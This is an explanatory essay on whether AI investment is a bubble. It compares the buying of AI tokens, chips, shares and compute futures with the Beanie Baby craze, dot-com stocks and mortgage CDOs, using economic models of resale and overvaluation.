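# Beanie Babies, dot-com stocks and mortgage CDOs as analogies for AI investment: were buyers paying for value?

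## What counts as a bubble, and what buyers of AI are buying

An economic bubble is a period in which something sells for well above what it is worth to own or use. Since at least 2024, investors, economists and journalists have argued over whether artificial intelligence is in one. The question attracts interest because the sums are large. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that projects AI-related capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) of about $765 billion in 2026 and about $1.6 trillion a year by 2031.

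Both sides of the argument over AI investment compare it with the Beanie Baby craze, the dot-com share boom and the trade in mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. People overpaid in all three, but for different things and different reasons, so the comparisons are of little use without definitions.

### Value, price and the gap between them

The fundamental value of an asset is what it is worth to someone who holds it for good: its expected future payments or use, discounted for time and risk. Discounting means counting a dollar due later as less than a dollar in hand, and a doubtful dollar as less than a sure one. Take a share that will pay $5 a year for ever. To a buyer who wants a yearly return of 10 per cent it is worth $50, because $5 is 10 per cent of $50. If the share trades at $80, the other $30 is the bubble component:

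price = fundamental value + bubble component

The economist Joseph Stiglitz described that second term in 1990. In Wang and Chen's restatement, an asset has a bubble component if its price is high today only because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow, and not because of anything the asset will pay.

Such expectations have to keep rising. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, derives the condition for the simplest case, in which everyone agrees about the future. In the example above, the $5 dividend gives the holder a 10 per cent return on $50 and nothing on the remaining $30. The holder will accept this only if that $30, the bubble, grows by 10 per cent a year, to $33 after one year and about $78 after ten.

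A toy or an hour of work by a piece of software pays its buyer no income, but it has a use value, which is the most the buyer would pay if they could never resell it. Anything they pay above that, only because they expect to resell it for more, is the resale component. The same split applies to shares. In *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, Harrison and Kreps (1978) count investors as speculating when they pay more for a stock than they would if they had to keep it. In their worked example, a share worth at most 1.45 to anyone who keeps it must sell for at least 1.75 once investors can trade.

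In everyday speech, a bubble is a price that shot up and then crashed. Economists mostly avoid that usage, and past booms offer one reason. *Why Bubbles Occur* reports that Robin Greenwood and colleagues counted 40 episodes between 1928 and 2012 in which the shares of an American industry more than doubled in two years. In 21 of them, prices fell by at least 40 per cent within the next two years. In the other 19, prices kept rising, by an average of 46 per cent over two years. A steep rise is therefore weak evidence of overpricing, and even a crash may only mean that circumstances changed.

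The economists' definition has its own problem, which is that nobody can observe fundamental value. The value of a house depends on rents decades from now, and the value of an AI company depends on future profits in markets that may not exist yet. Wang and Chen repeat a warning from Eugene Fama, the economist best known for defending efficient markets. When a share looks overpriced, either the market has made a mistake or the analyst's model has left something out, and nobody can tell which from the price alone. The warning matters a great deal for AI, because a modest change in the assumed profit margin, or in the number of years a chip stays useful, greatly changes the estimated value.

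### Three ways to pay too much

Stiglitz's definition covers buyers who are counting on the next buyer. Brunnermeier (2008), in *Bubbles*, likewise defines a bubble as a price that exceeds fundamental value because owners believe they can resell for even more. Buying on that belief can be rational as long as another buyer turns up. But someone has to be left holding the asset, and no sensible person overpays for something they must keep. Beanie Babies, the plush toys that American collectors hoarded and traded in the second half of the 1990s, are the usual example.

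Other buyers want an asset for the income it will produce, but overestimate that income. They may not plan to resell, and they believe the price is at or below fundamental value. *Diagnostic Bubbles* (Bordalo and Gennaioli, 2018) models investors who overreact to good news about what an asset will earn, so that the price overshoots and later crashes. The standard example is the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors bought shares in young internet companies. An index of those shares peaked in March 2000 and lost more than 75 per cent by the end of that year.

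A third mistake is to underestimate risk. Suppose a bond promises $105 in a year and the going interest rate is 5 per cent. A buyer who thinks the bond is safe will pay $100. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it pays only half, the expected payment is $99.75, which is worth $95 today, and less to a buyer who dislikes risk. The bond never pays more than it promised, so no good outcome can offset the bad one. The usual example is the mortgage CDO of the years up to 2007. A CDO, or collateralized debt obligation, is a security that pools debts and sells claims on the pool, with holders of the top claims paid first. *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) argues that buyers of top-rated mortgage securities wanted something as safe as government bonds, and that both they and the banks that built the securities overlooked certain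 unlikely outcomes. They knew that house prices could fall, but were surprised by the speed of the fall and by its effect on securities with the highest credit rating.

Matching each episode to one mistake is at best a first approximation. Brunnermeier lists internet shares among his examples of buying to resell, which would put them beside the Beanie Babies. The mistakes also reinforce one another. In Bordalo and Gennaioli's model, a mild overreaction to news grows into a large bubble once investors start buying for resale. Each pairing therefore needs checking against what is known about the buyers, and different mistakes require different evidence. Whether people kept or sold what they bought is good evidence of whether they were buying to resell, but almost no evidence of whether a lender misjudged the risk of default.

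### The chain of purchases

"Buying AI" can mean several different purchases, from a law firm paying for a chatbot to a pension fund buying shares in the chatbot's maker. The customer buys either a subscription or tokens, the units of text (each roughly a short word or part of a word) in which suppliers measure and bill AI use. The supplier is often an AI lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that develops leading models. The lab needs compute, meaning processing capacity, most of it on specialised chips in data centres. It rents much of that from hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle among them) that build most of the data centres. Shareholders and lenders finance all of these companies.

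| Purchase | What the buyer receives | Can the buyer resell it? | What has to happen for the purchase to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer buys tokens or a subscription | Answers, computer code, finished tasks: a service used up as the supplier delivers it | No. The customer can sell work done with its help, but not the service itself | The help is worth more to the customer than it costs |
| An AI lab buys compute | Hours of processing, and the models that the lab trains or runs in those hours | Not once used. Unused hours only where the contract allows subletting | Customers pay the lab more than the compute and its other costs |
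| A hyperscaler buys chips and buildings | Equipment that can earn rent, or serve the company's own products, for some years | Yes, though used chips normally fetch less than new ones | Rent and other income cover the cost before the equipment is obsolete |
| An investor buys shares | A claim on future profits, with no fixed amount or date | Yes: listed shares on any trading day, private shares with more difficulty | Profits justify the price, or a later buyer pays more |
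| A lender buys debt | A promise of interest and repayment, sometimes with chips or buildings as security | Often, at whatever price other lenders will pay | The borrower pays, or the security covers the loss |

Tokens, at the top of the table, have no resale component. They pay for a service that is consumed in use, so once the model has produced the answer, the customer has nothing left to sell. A software company may build a product on a lab's model and charge for it, but the tokens are then an ingredient in that product. Customers can still overpay if they sign up out of enthusiasm, or because a rival did, and find that the tool saves them nothing. They would have misjudged the tool's usefulness, not its resale value, and the mistake would show up as cancelled subscriptions.

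Chips are a less clear case because they last and can be resold. But they fit poorly as a speculative asset because they lose value quickly. Yicai's *美国AI投资热潮下的“内贷危机”* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese financial news service, points out that each new generation does more work for less money, which lowers both the rent on older chips and their value as loan collateral. Brunnermeier notes that commodities with close substitutes cannot sustain an ever-growing bubble, since buyers switch, and newer or rival chips are close substitutes.

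Second-hand prices still matter to those who lend against the chips. Yicai describes a $63 billion financing that several banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced in October 2026. A new company is to buy AI chips and network equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom supports the equipment's residual value, or what it will be worth later, for the benefit of the lenders with first claim. The lenders depend on Anthropic's rent and, if that falls short, on a guess about the price of used hardware. Nobody needs to expect that price to rise, but the lenders could lose money if it falls faster than they assumed.

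Buyers of shares also get the ability to resell them. Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. According to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion, its shares opened 34 per cent above the offering price, and it was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close that day. An investor who received shares at the offering price could have sold them at the opening for a third more, although Anthropic had not earned any more money in the meantime. This shows that a resale component could form, but it doesn't show that one did, because the offering price may have been too low.

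Debt is traded too, but its price has a ceiling because a bondholder can receive no more than the promised payments. Chabakauri (2020), in *“Quiet Bubbles” by Harrison Hong and David Sraer*, uses this limit to explain why overpriced debt attracts less speculative trading than overpriced shares, and why the credit boom of 2003 to 2007 was quiet, with high prices and little turnover. Lenders' doubts can still show up in bond yields. In mid-October 2026, some bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, traded at a yield of about 16 per cent because investors wanted more compensation for the risk of default, according to Yicai.

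### Why the answer can differ from link to link

Once the different purchases are separated, "is AI a bubble?" becomes several questions. Wang and Chen, writing in May 2026, assess the industry layer by layer, from chips and cloud platforms through data centres and AI labs to the applications that other companies build on the labs' models. They propose to judge each layer on its exposure to AI, its fundamentals, its price behaviour, the hype around it and how likely its capital expenditure is to pay for itself. Each layer then gets one of four labels. A "buildout" is heavy investment with plausible income behind it. In a "boom", growth is fast and uncertain, but fundamentals are improving alongside prices. "Bubble risk" means that prices are outrunning fundamentals, and a "fragile bubble" adds dependence on outside finance and worsening economics. Statistical work on share prices has also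 become more specific. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) tests each firm separately, on the grounds that optimism about AI reaches platform companies and chip companies through different channels.

Wang and Chen rate the leading chip companies highest. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, reported revenue of $81.6 billion for a single quarter, $75.2 billion of it from data centres, and its margins are high. The worries are that a few customers account for most of the demand and that some may have placed duplicate orders during the shortage. Wang and Chen are more doubtful about speculative data-centre projects, where the equipment may not last as long as the loan that paid for it, about AI labs whose private valuations outsiders could not check, and about application companies that put a thin layer of software on someone else's model. Their overall verdict is "a real technological revolution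 with localized bubble dynamics".

That verdict is a judgement based on other people's evidence. The paper sets out a framework and a research design but makes no new estimates, so its labels are not test results. It is also slightly out of date, because Anthropic now has to publish accounts, which removes some of the secrecy the paper raised as a concern in May. The paper's layers group companies by what they sell, while the table above groups buyers by what they buy, so one company can appear in several rows. For example, a hyperscaler may buy its chips sensibly while its shareholders overpay for its shares.

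Customers could also get excellent value from AI while shareholders get poor value. If labs compete fiercely, prices fall and most of the benefit goes to the people who use the models. Under Wang and Chen's simple test for the equipment, yearly AI revenue must cover running costs, the return that investors require, and one year's share of the capital expenditure. Take a data centre that costs $10 billion, with running costs of $1 billion a year and investors who require 10 per cent. If the equipment lasts five years, the data centre needs $4 billion of revenue a year. If the equipment lasts only three, the data centre needs about $5.3 billion a year, though its customers might be equally happy in both cases.

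The word "localized" may mislead by suggesting that trouble at one layer would stay there. Nvidia's $75.2 billion is real income, but for the companies that paid it, it is mostly capital expenditure they have yet to earn back. Demand for chips is derived demand, meaning it exists because people want what the chips produce or because someone expects that they will. Wang and Chen recognise the danger. One of the hypotheses they leave for others to test is that risk rises when companies justify their spending by future demand from firms whose own revenue depends on more AI spending elsewhere. The chip layer can look the soundest of all while the orders continue, but how long they continue depends on purchases further down the chain.

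## The case that AI buyers pay for use, not for resale

One common defence of AI investment is that customers who buy tokens can't be buying them to resell, so the spending on chips and data centres serves a real need. On this view, comparisons with past crazes are misplaced.

### Tokens, busy chips and agents

Neil Movva, a former Nvidia engineer, argued in August 2026 that people who buy AI tokens get the value at once and nobody hoards them, whereas investors in 2000 were betting on an unknown future. He concludes that spending on compute to serve those buyers rests on real, present demand, and that the speculative collapse of 2000 will not repeat itself. *这次和2000年最大的区别* ("The biggest difference between this time and 2000"), a short item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, summarises his argument.

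Movva has a stake in this because he co-founded Sail Research, which runs AI models for customers' agents, as Lazarus (2026) describes in *Former Apple engineer thinks AI infrastructure is built for the wrong future*. An agent is software that works through a long task on its own by calling a model repeatedly. Sail raised $80 million at a valuation of $450 million, and within months of opening its service in March 2026 it was processing trillions of tokens a week. One customer, Detail.dev, has agents spend three or four hours searching a body of code for bugs that a five-minute review would miss. Movva's stake doesn't make him wrong about purchases like that one. The search uses up the tokens whether or not it finds bugs, so Detail.dev can't resell them.

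In October 2025, David George interviewed Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, at an event held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In the transcript, *Gavin Baker and David George on Positional Strategy in AI*, Baker recalls that most of the optical fibre in the ground in 2000 was dark, meaning it carried no traffic, and says that today "there are no dark GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI models run). He adds that the biggest buyers of GPUs had raised their return on invested capital by about ten percentage points since they stepped up their spending. George suggests that use grew so quickly because anyone online can use a new AI tool on the day it opens, whereas the early internet needed both websites and visitors, which took time to build up together.

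Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, used to take the idea of an AI bubble seriously and argued that bubbles can do good. *Agents Over Bubbles* (March 2026) explains why he changed his mind. The first chatbots needed a lot of compute for training but little for each answer. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, use many more tokens because they work through a problem before they reply. Their answers were also better, so people asked more questions. Agents use many more tokens still, since a coding agent writes a program, runs it, finds the fault and tries again. Thompson dates the shift to agents to December 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began to complete tasks that took hours. He also thinks demand can rise sharply without many new users, because one person can direct several agents at once. Every hyperscaler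 says it has more demand than it can serve, so he regards their capital expenditure as badly needed rather than speculative.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts rough numbers on that claim. It estimates how many tokens a second Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all run one leading open model. They could have produced 20 billion for short requests, but only 500 million for very long ones, such as those agents make when working on a large body of code. Epoch AI put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grows about 3.4-fold. At those rates the ratio of demand to capacity nearly triples every year, so even a fivefold surplus would last only about eighteen months.

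Epoch AI stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, and they support a weaker claim than Thompson's. The chips of late 2025 could still have handled all of the world's traffic if the requests were short or of medium length. Capacity was tight for long requests, so the case for a general shortage depends on agents continuing to spread.

### How resale adds to a price

The argument so far relies on the idea that resale inflates prices. Harrison and Kreps showed that investors will pay more for a share they can resell than for one they must keep. This is easiest to follow with small numbers.

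Suppose an asset will pay either $100 or nothing. Before it does, some news will arrive. Everyone agrees that the news is equally likely to be good or bad, but they disagree about how much it should change the estimated chance of payment. Group A will put that chance at 80 per cent after good news and 20 per cent after bad news. Group B will put it at 60 per cent after good news and 40 per cent after bad news.

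| | After good news | After bad news | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to group A if it must keep the asset | $80 | $20 | $50 |
| Worth to group B if it must keep the asset | $60 | $40 | $50 |
| Price if owners can resell | $80 | $40 | $60 |

A buyer from either group who had to keep the asset would pay $50 today, the average of the two outcomes. If owners can resell, the asset ends up with whichever group values it more. Group A values it more after good news, at $80, and group B values it more after bad news, at $40. The average of those two prices is $60, so a buyer from either group will pay $60 now, including a resale component of $10.

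Nobody in this example expects the price to rise, since tomorrow's average price is $60, the same as today's. Each owner expects only that, if the news goes one way, someone else will value the asset more than they do. A member of group A plans to sell after bad news, getting $40 for something they will then think is worth $20. When everyone agrees about the future, as in the Chicago Fed's example, a bubble can last only by growing, but disagreement can support one that doesn't grow.

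The example assumes that buyers are risk-neutral (they care only about the average payment), that nobody discounts later payments, and that each group has enough money to bid the price up to its own valuation. It also assumes that nobody can sell short, which means borrowing the asset, selling it and buying it back later. The result depends heavily on that last assumption. After good news, members of group B think an $80 asset is worth $60. They would sell borrowed units until the price fell, but if they can't, their opinion has no effect on the price.

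*Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) explains why such disagreements might keep arising. In its model, each group puts too much trust in a different source of information, so the groups take turns being more optimistic. An owner therefore holds both the asset and an option to sell it to the other group, and that option is worth more when opinions swing more widely. The asset changes hands at each swing, so these bubbles come with heavy trading. The model also predicts that a small tax on trades would reduce trading sharply but overpricing only slightly.

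Token buyers have no such option. Disagreement about what AI will be worth next year gives nobody a reason to pay more for an answer today than it is worth to them today. A customer who expects token prices to rise could pay in advance, but would make a trading profit only if the supplier fixed the price and let customers transfer their credit. Movva is therefore right about tokens, but he also claims that the spending behind them is sound. That conclusion also requires that customers be right about what tokens are worth and that what is true of tokens be true of chips.

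### Overpricing without resale

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether a ban on resale is enough to keep prices sensible. The standard design comes from *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988). Volunteers received cash and units of an artificial asset, then traded, usually for 15 periods. At the end of each period, every unit paid the same dividend, drawn at random from a list that all the traders had seen. In one version, the dividend was equally likely to be 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, an average of 24 cents. A unit was worth $3.60 at the start (15 times 24 cents), $3.36 after the first dividend, and 24 cents before the last.

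Anyone could work out that schedule, and prices should have stepped down with it. In 14 of 22 experiments, prices rose above it and then crashed. Traders with experience in such markets produced fewer bubbles but still produced some.

*Nonspeculative Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets* (Lei, Noussair and Plott, 2001) found that an asset's price can rise above the value of its dividends and then crash even when buyers cannot resell it. Each participant could either only buy or only sell, so the only reason to buy was to collect the dividends. This excluded the obvious explanation, that traders knew what the asset was worth but hoped to sell it to someone who didn't. Some buyers paid more than the remaining dividends could have come to even with the luckiest draws, which was a mistake that no belief about other traders could justify.

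Lei, Noussair and Plott also suspected that people were trading because the experiment gave them nothing else to do. When they opened a market in a second good, trading in the original asset fell sharply, though overpricing still occurred. Later work suggests that participants were confused by an asset that loses value on a schedule. *Thar She Bursts* (Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl, 2012) found that prices stayed much closer to value when the instructions described the asset as stock in a gold mine that was running out.

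A ban on resale therefore removes one cause of overpricing, but buyers can still misjudge what something is worth. The volunteers had a printed list of the possible dividends, and a company that buys AI for its staff has no such list. However, the company pays by the month or by the token, so it can learn what it gets for its money and stop buying. Since experience reduced the bubbles in the laboratory, errors about the use value of tokens should be smaller and shorter-lived than errors by those who sign a five-year lease.

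Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against mortgage securities before 2008, thinks the misjudgement is widespread. He criticises "tokenmaxxing", the practice of using as many tokens as possible because managers count them, which Moneywise quotes him describing as "management-mandated overconsumption". He says executives treat heavy use of AI as proof of productivity, whatever it does for the business. Even if Burry is right, Movva would still be right that people use their tokens at once, but they would be using many of them to little purpose. Epoch AI's demand figures would then be suspect too, because they are partly extrapolated to software engineers around the world from the number of tokens that Apple and Meta staff use, or may use. Evidence from workplaces is needed to show how much customers gain.

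Burry says that companies burn tokens partly to show investors that they are committed to AI. To the extent that this is true, the benefit of buying tokens depends on what investors will then pay for the company's shares. Tokens can't be resold, but some of the demand for them would still come from speculation in shares.

### From tokens to chips and shares

Movva's claim that buyers get their value at once is true of tokens but much less true of chips. A chip produces tokens for years, so its buyer has to guess what customers will pay in its third and fourth years as well as its first. That is a bet on an unknown future, which is what Movva says was wrong with 2000. Customers in 2000 were also buying for use. People who paid a monthly fee for internet access went online the same evening and could not resell the connection. Their demand was real, but shareholders in internet companies still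 lost most of their money.

Baker's observation about busy chips has a similar weakness. His evidence is that GPUs were "melting from overuse" in training runs. Labs pay to train, or build, a model in the hope of selling its services later, so a chip can be in constant use before any customer has paid for anything. Heavy use distinguishes these chips from unlit fibre, but it doesn't make them profitable.

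A buyer can overpay for a chip even if paying customers use it around the clock. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, a buyer who expects that rent to hold for four years of constant use expects about $105,000 before running costs. If the rent halves after the first year, the chip brings in about $66,000 for the same use. Utilisation figures would not show that a buyer who paid $80,000 had overpaid.

Rents could well fall. In July 2026 the technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, called the current situation "transitory". A trillion dollars or more of new data centre capacity is coming, and suppliers keep finding ways to get more tokens from each chip. Movva told Lazarus that token prices had been flat or rising for six months, as one would expect in a shortage. Buyers in a shortage pay no more than the service is worth to them, so the high price reflects real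 use, but it is a poor guide to what they will pay once the shortage ends. Thompson argues that agents will keep demand ahead of supply. Epoch AI's growth rates support him while they last, but neither he nor Epoch AI can say how long that will be.

Some buyers may not be weighing future rents at all. Baker repeats a second-hand story that Google co-founder Larry Page said he would be happy to go bankrupt rather than lose the AI race. Baker believes the remark reflects the attitude at Google and perhaps at Meta. A company that thinks this way could pay far more for chips than they will ever earn, even though it has no plan to resell them. Baker expected returns on capital at the big buyers to fall slightly in 2026.

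Speculation on resale can take hold most easily in shares. Tokens are protected from it because customers consume them, which nobody does with a share. The newsletter Fintech Brain Food also argues that speculation in AI "lives one layer up, in the equity", but its reason is that GPUs are sold out years ahead and outsiders cannot get them. The conclusion is plausible but the reason is weak, because concert tickets sell out too and touts resell them at a profit. Investors in AI companies disagree about the future, change their minds often and can sell on any trading day, which are the conditions that Harrison and Kreps described. Short selling holds prices down to some extent at a large listed company such as Nvidia, but it is much harder at a company whose shares don't trade publicly.

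None of this shows that AI shares are too expensive, but the argument that customers pay to use AI doesn't show that the shares are fairly priced either, because it is about buying the service rather than the shares. The argument is even less useful to lenders, who worry about whether the borrower will repay.

### Markets in resold compute

Compute that a company has reserved but not yet used falls between tokens, which nobody can resell, and shares, which anyone can. A block of GPU time for next March is an asset until March comes. If the contract allows it, a company that reserved more than it needs can sublet the excess and may make a profit. AI companies already rent capacity to one another. According to Fintech Brain Food, Anthropic pays a rival $1.25 billion a month for compute because it cannot get enough of its own.

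A bubble can form in such an asset even though its value shrinks every month and ends on a known date. The laboratory asset of Smith, Suchanek and Williams had the same features, and traders overpriced it more often than not. A unit with 15 dividends to come resembles a 15-month lease that the holder can sell at any time. Professionals who trade GPU time should do better than first-time volunteers, particularly as they already know that a lease runs out.

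In 2026 several exchanges tried to make the price of compute tradable. *The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026) describes exchanges partnering with new benchmark firms to "create a tradable asset class around GPU compute". The exchanges need benchmarks because GPU time, unlike oil, has had no public reference price.

CME Group, the Chicago exchange company, announced the most prominent plan on 11 August. 金融界's *两款算力期货，10月5日挂牌* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes it. Silicon Data collects GPU rental prices every day from cloud companies, data centres and private rental deals, and calculates an hourly rental price for each of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. CME would list a futures contract, an agreement today on a price for a later date, for each chip's rental price. Each contract would cover one month's rent of one GPU.

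Suppose the rent is $3 an hour when a trader buys a contract. A month has about 730 hours, so the contract covers about $2,190 of rent. If the rent then rises to $4, the buyer gains about $730 and the seller loses the same amount. An AI lab could use that gain to offset its higher bills, while a data centre owner could sell contracts to protect itself against a fall in rents. A CME executive compared the contracts to oil futures, and they would let speculators bet on the price of compute in either direction without intending to use any.

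CME planned to launch its GPU futures on 5 October. Dina (2026) reported the date as settled in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, but the contracts still needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator. By September it was clear that approval would not come in time (Campbell, *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, had already complained about the long review, objecting that Kalshi, which runs a prediction market, was already offering a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). In late October he was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*).

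The regulator had asked for public comment and received more than 100 responses by 29 October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval on 18 November. *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that day that the start-up plans to build price indexes, trading tools and technology for physical delivery, which would let a contract end with the delivery of GPU time.

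In late 2026, compute was therefore partly tradable through subletting, private deals and Kalshi's product, and perhaps soon would be on regulated exchanges. The new contracts seem to weaken Movva's case, because they let people do something with compute other than use it, but their effect on prices is less clear. Every futures contract has a seller as well as a buyer, so people who expect rents to fall can bet on it as easily as those who expect them to rise. The pessimists in the example with groups A and B could not do this. The contracts also settle against rents actually paid for GPU time, which limits how far enthusiasm can raise their price. Without them, a pessimist about GPU rents has few ways to act on that view except to bet against the shares and bonds of companies that depend on those rents.

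## Beanie Babies, and the case that AI buying is a craze of the same kind

A Beanie Baby produced no income, so anyone who paid far more than the toy was worth to play with or look at was relying on a later buyer. That makes the craze an unusually clear case of buying to resell. It is also the least flattering comparison for AI investment, because almost nothing of value remained when the craze ended.

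### How the craze worked

Ty Warner, an American toy salesman, created Beanie Babies for children in 1993. They were small plush animals filled with plastic pellets that sold for about $5 in shops. Zac Bissonnette tells their story in *The Great Beanie Baby Bubble*, whose introduction appears in WPSU's *The Beanie Baby Boom And Bust* (2015). Children with pocket money bought them first, followed by their mothers. By the end of 1998, one of the company's sales representatives saw mostly "creepy, belligerent men" in the queues.

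Warner's company, Ty Inc., sold only through small toy and gift shops, and from about 1995 it limited each shop to 36 of each design a month. It also "retired" designs, meaning it stopped making them, so anyone who wanted one had to buy it from an owner. The first retired designs rose steeply in price, and many collectors assumed later ones would too. They stocked up on current designs while they could, which emptied the shops faster and made the toys look even scarcer.

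Publishers sold to people interested in the toys' resale prices. A self-published book of ten-year price forecasts sold more than three million copies, and a monthly magazine, *Mary Beth's Beanie World*, reached a million paid copies. One advertiser in the magazine offered hard plastic lockets to protect the toys' paper tags, which were printed with an instruction to remove them before giving the toy to a child. The advertiser asked readers how they protected an investment that rises by 8,400 per cent, an increase that would take a $5 toy to $425.

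The auction site eBay, which opened in 1995, gave these owners a national market. Sellers paid between 25 cents and $2 to list an item, plus 1.25 to 5 per cent of the final price, according to eBay. Beanie Babies sold there for an average of $30, Bissonnette writes. At that price, someone who had paid $5 in a shop made at least $21 after the standard fees. In September 1998, CNNfn's *eBAY* (1998) described the company as one that "sells everything from Beanie Babies to computers". eBay's shares had just risen 163 per cent on their first day of trading.

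Bissonnette dates the peak to Ty's Christmas party on 12 December 1998, where Warner gave his staff numbered red bears. Within weeks, those bears were selling for $5,000 or more. The Hustle's *The Beanie Baby Bubble of '99* recounts that one night in 1999, Ty announced another round of retirements and prices did not move. Collectors panicked and listed large numbers of toys on eBay.

Ty also announced that it would stop making Beanie Babies altogether in December 1999, and issued a bear called The End. This did not help prices, even though collectors valued retired designs and every design would soon be retired. Retirement had raised prices largely because buyers expected it to, and owners now had a vast number of carefully preserved toys to sell. Fans then voted to keep the line in a public vote held by Ty, and production resumed in 2000, but the resale market did not recover. In 2010 Bissonnette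 saw an auction house sell at least 500 of the toys, all with tag lockets, for less than $100 in total. By 2015 he put the value of a surviving toy at about 50 cents, according to Fortune (2015).

### What a $30 toy was worth

A child who played with a $5 toy got what the parents had paid for. If the shop price is a fair estimate of use value, the average eBay price divides like this:

$30 price = $5 use value + $25 resale component

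The split is rough, because some collectors enjoyed completing a set and would have paid more than $5 for a missing design even if they could never sell it. For them, part of the $25 was use value. Other buyers sealed the toy in a plastic box and got very little use from it. The later price of 50 cents does not settle why people bought, because it reflects a glut of old toys as well as the end of hopes for resale. The best evidence of motive is what the owners did at the time. The collection that Bissonnette saw at auction came with price guides and with spreadsheets listing what the owner had paid for each toy and its supposed value.

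The $30 average covers only the toys that people chose to resell. The number resold depends on the toys' share of eBay's trade, for which there are several figures. Bissonnette puts it at 10 per cent of all sales in late 1998. In a list of risks for investors published in spring 1999, eBay said that about 7 per cent of its listings involved Beanie Babies at times during the last quarter of 1998. Both may be right, because Bissonnette's figure is a share of the money spent and eBay's is a share of the number of auctions.

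eBay reported that its users traded $439 million of goods of all kinds in the first nine months of 1998 and $307 million in the last three (eBay 1999). If Beanie Babies made up ten per cent of that, their sales on the site came to about $75 million, or 2.5 million toys at $30 each. Ty's sales that year exceeded $1.4 billion, nearly all at a wholesale price of $2.50, which implies about 560 million toys. On these figures, Ty sold more than 200 new toys for each one traded on eBay. Flea markets and dealers handled many other resales, but most Beanie Babies probably never had a buyer at $30.

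The same accounts show that everything sold on eBay in the first nine months of 1997 came to $51 million. That rules out the popular claim, made in Mental Floss for example, that the site handled half a billion dollars of Beanie Baby sales that year.

Ty's profits were real. Warner told his partner at the time that the company had earned $700 million before tax in 1998, more than the toy makers Mattel and Hasbro combined. The Hustle puts the profit at over $1 billion, which looks too high because it would be more than 70 per cent of sales. Warner was the only shareholder, so Ty had no public investors to report to, and both figures are second-hand. On either figure, Ty did very well. Early sellers did too, but a collector who paid $30 for a toy in 1998 and still had it in 2015 had lost 98 per cent.

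Of the $30 resale price, Ty received $2.50, the shop received another $2.50, and the other $25 went to whoever resold the toy. But the hope of resale also raised Ty's sales, since collectors bought far more toys than children would have. A supplier can have record sales, high margins and empty shelves while many of its customers are speculating. People who defend AI investment often point to chip companies' revenue and the shortage of chips. Ty could have pointed to high revenue and shortages in 1998 too, so this evidence alone doesn't establish why customers are buying.

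### The greater-fool argument

Critics who compare AI buying to this kind of craze tend to cite the Dutch tulip bulbs of the 1630s, not Beanie Babies. The argument is much the same, and Bissonnette calls the toy craze a modern American version of the tulip bubble. Some writers mention tulips only to reject the comparison. An article from the World Economic Forum attributes the habit of equating an Nvidia share with a tulip bulb to cautionary tales. Edwards (2025), in *Sam Altman might be right*, writes that "no one thinks AI is made of tulips", because OpenAI has a real business, though he still thinks some technology shares are overvalued.

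Edwards's distinction offers limited reassurance, because an asset can be worth something and still be overpriced. He describes a classic bubble as one in which the asset will never be worth its price or has an underlying value close to zero. A Beanie Baby was worth about $5 to a child, but the people who paid $30 still overpaid. Likewise, proving that an AI company has some value doesn't show how much of its share price depends on resale.

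In *Yes, the AI Stock Bubble Is a Bubble* (Mind Matters, 2025), the economist Gary Smith argues that AI buying is a craze. In his account, a new invention earns real profits, so the shares of the companies behind it rise. Other people see their neighbours getting rich and buy in because they fear missing out. They pay what Smith calls a foolish price because they hope to sell to an even bigger fool. The strategy works as long as new buyers keep arriving and pushing up the price. Once the price stops rising, speculators have no reason to buy and the shares collapse.

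Smith's best example is the safety bicycle of the late 1800s. It was a great improvement on earlier models, and its makers earned substantial profits, but their shares still tripled in three months and then crashed. The greater-fool argument can therefore apply to useful products, so someone who thinks AI is very useful can accept it.

Smith goes further and argues that language models are too unreliable to earn much revenue. OpenAI's growth has weakened that argument. He put the company's 2024 revenue from paid subscribers at about $2.7 billion, with modest revenue from other sources. By August 2025 its total annualized revenue had reached about $13 billion, according to a JPMorgan analyst whom Edwards quotes, and it has grown a great deal since.

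The rest of the case is weak because almost any steep rise in price fits it. A high price relative to today's profits may come from people who hope to sell to a greater fool, or equally from people who expect large profits and mean to wait for them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that investors are "overexcited" about AI, which fits both explanations. Telling the two apart requires evidence about the buyers, comparable to the lockets and spreadsheets of the toy collectors.

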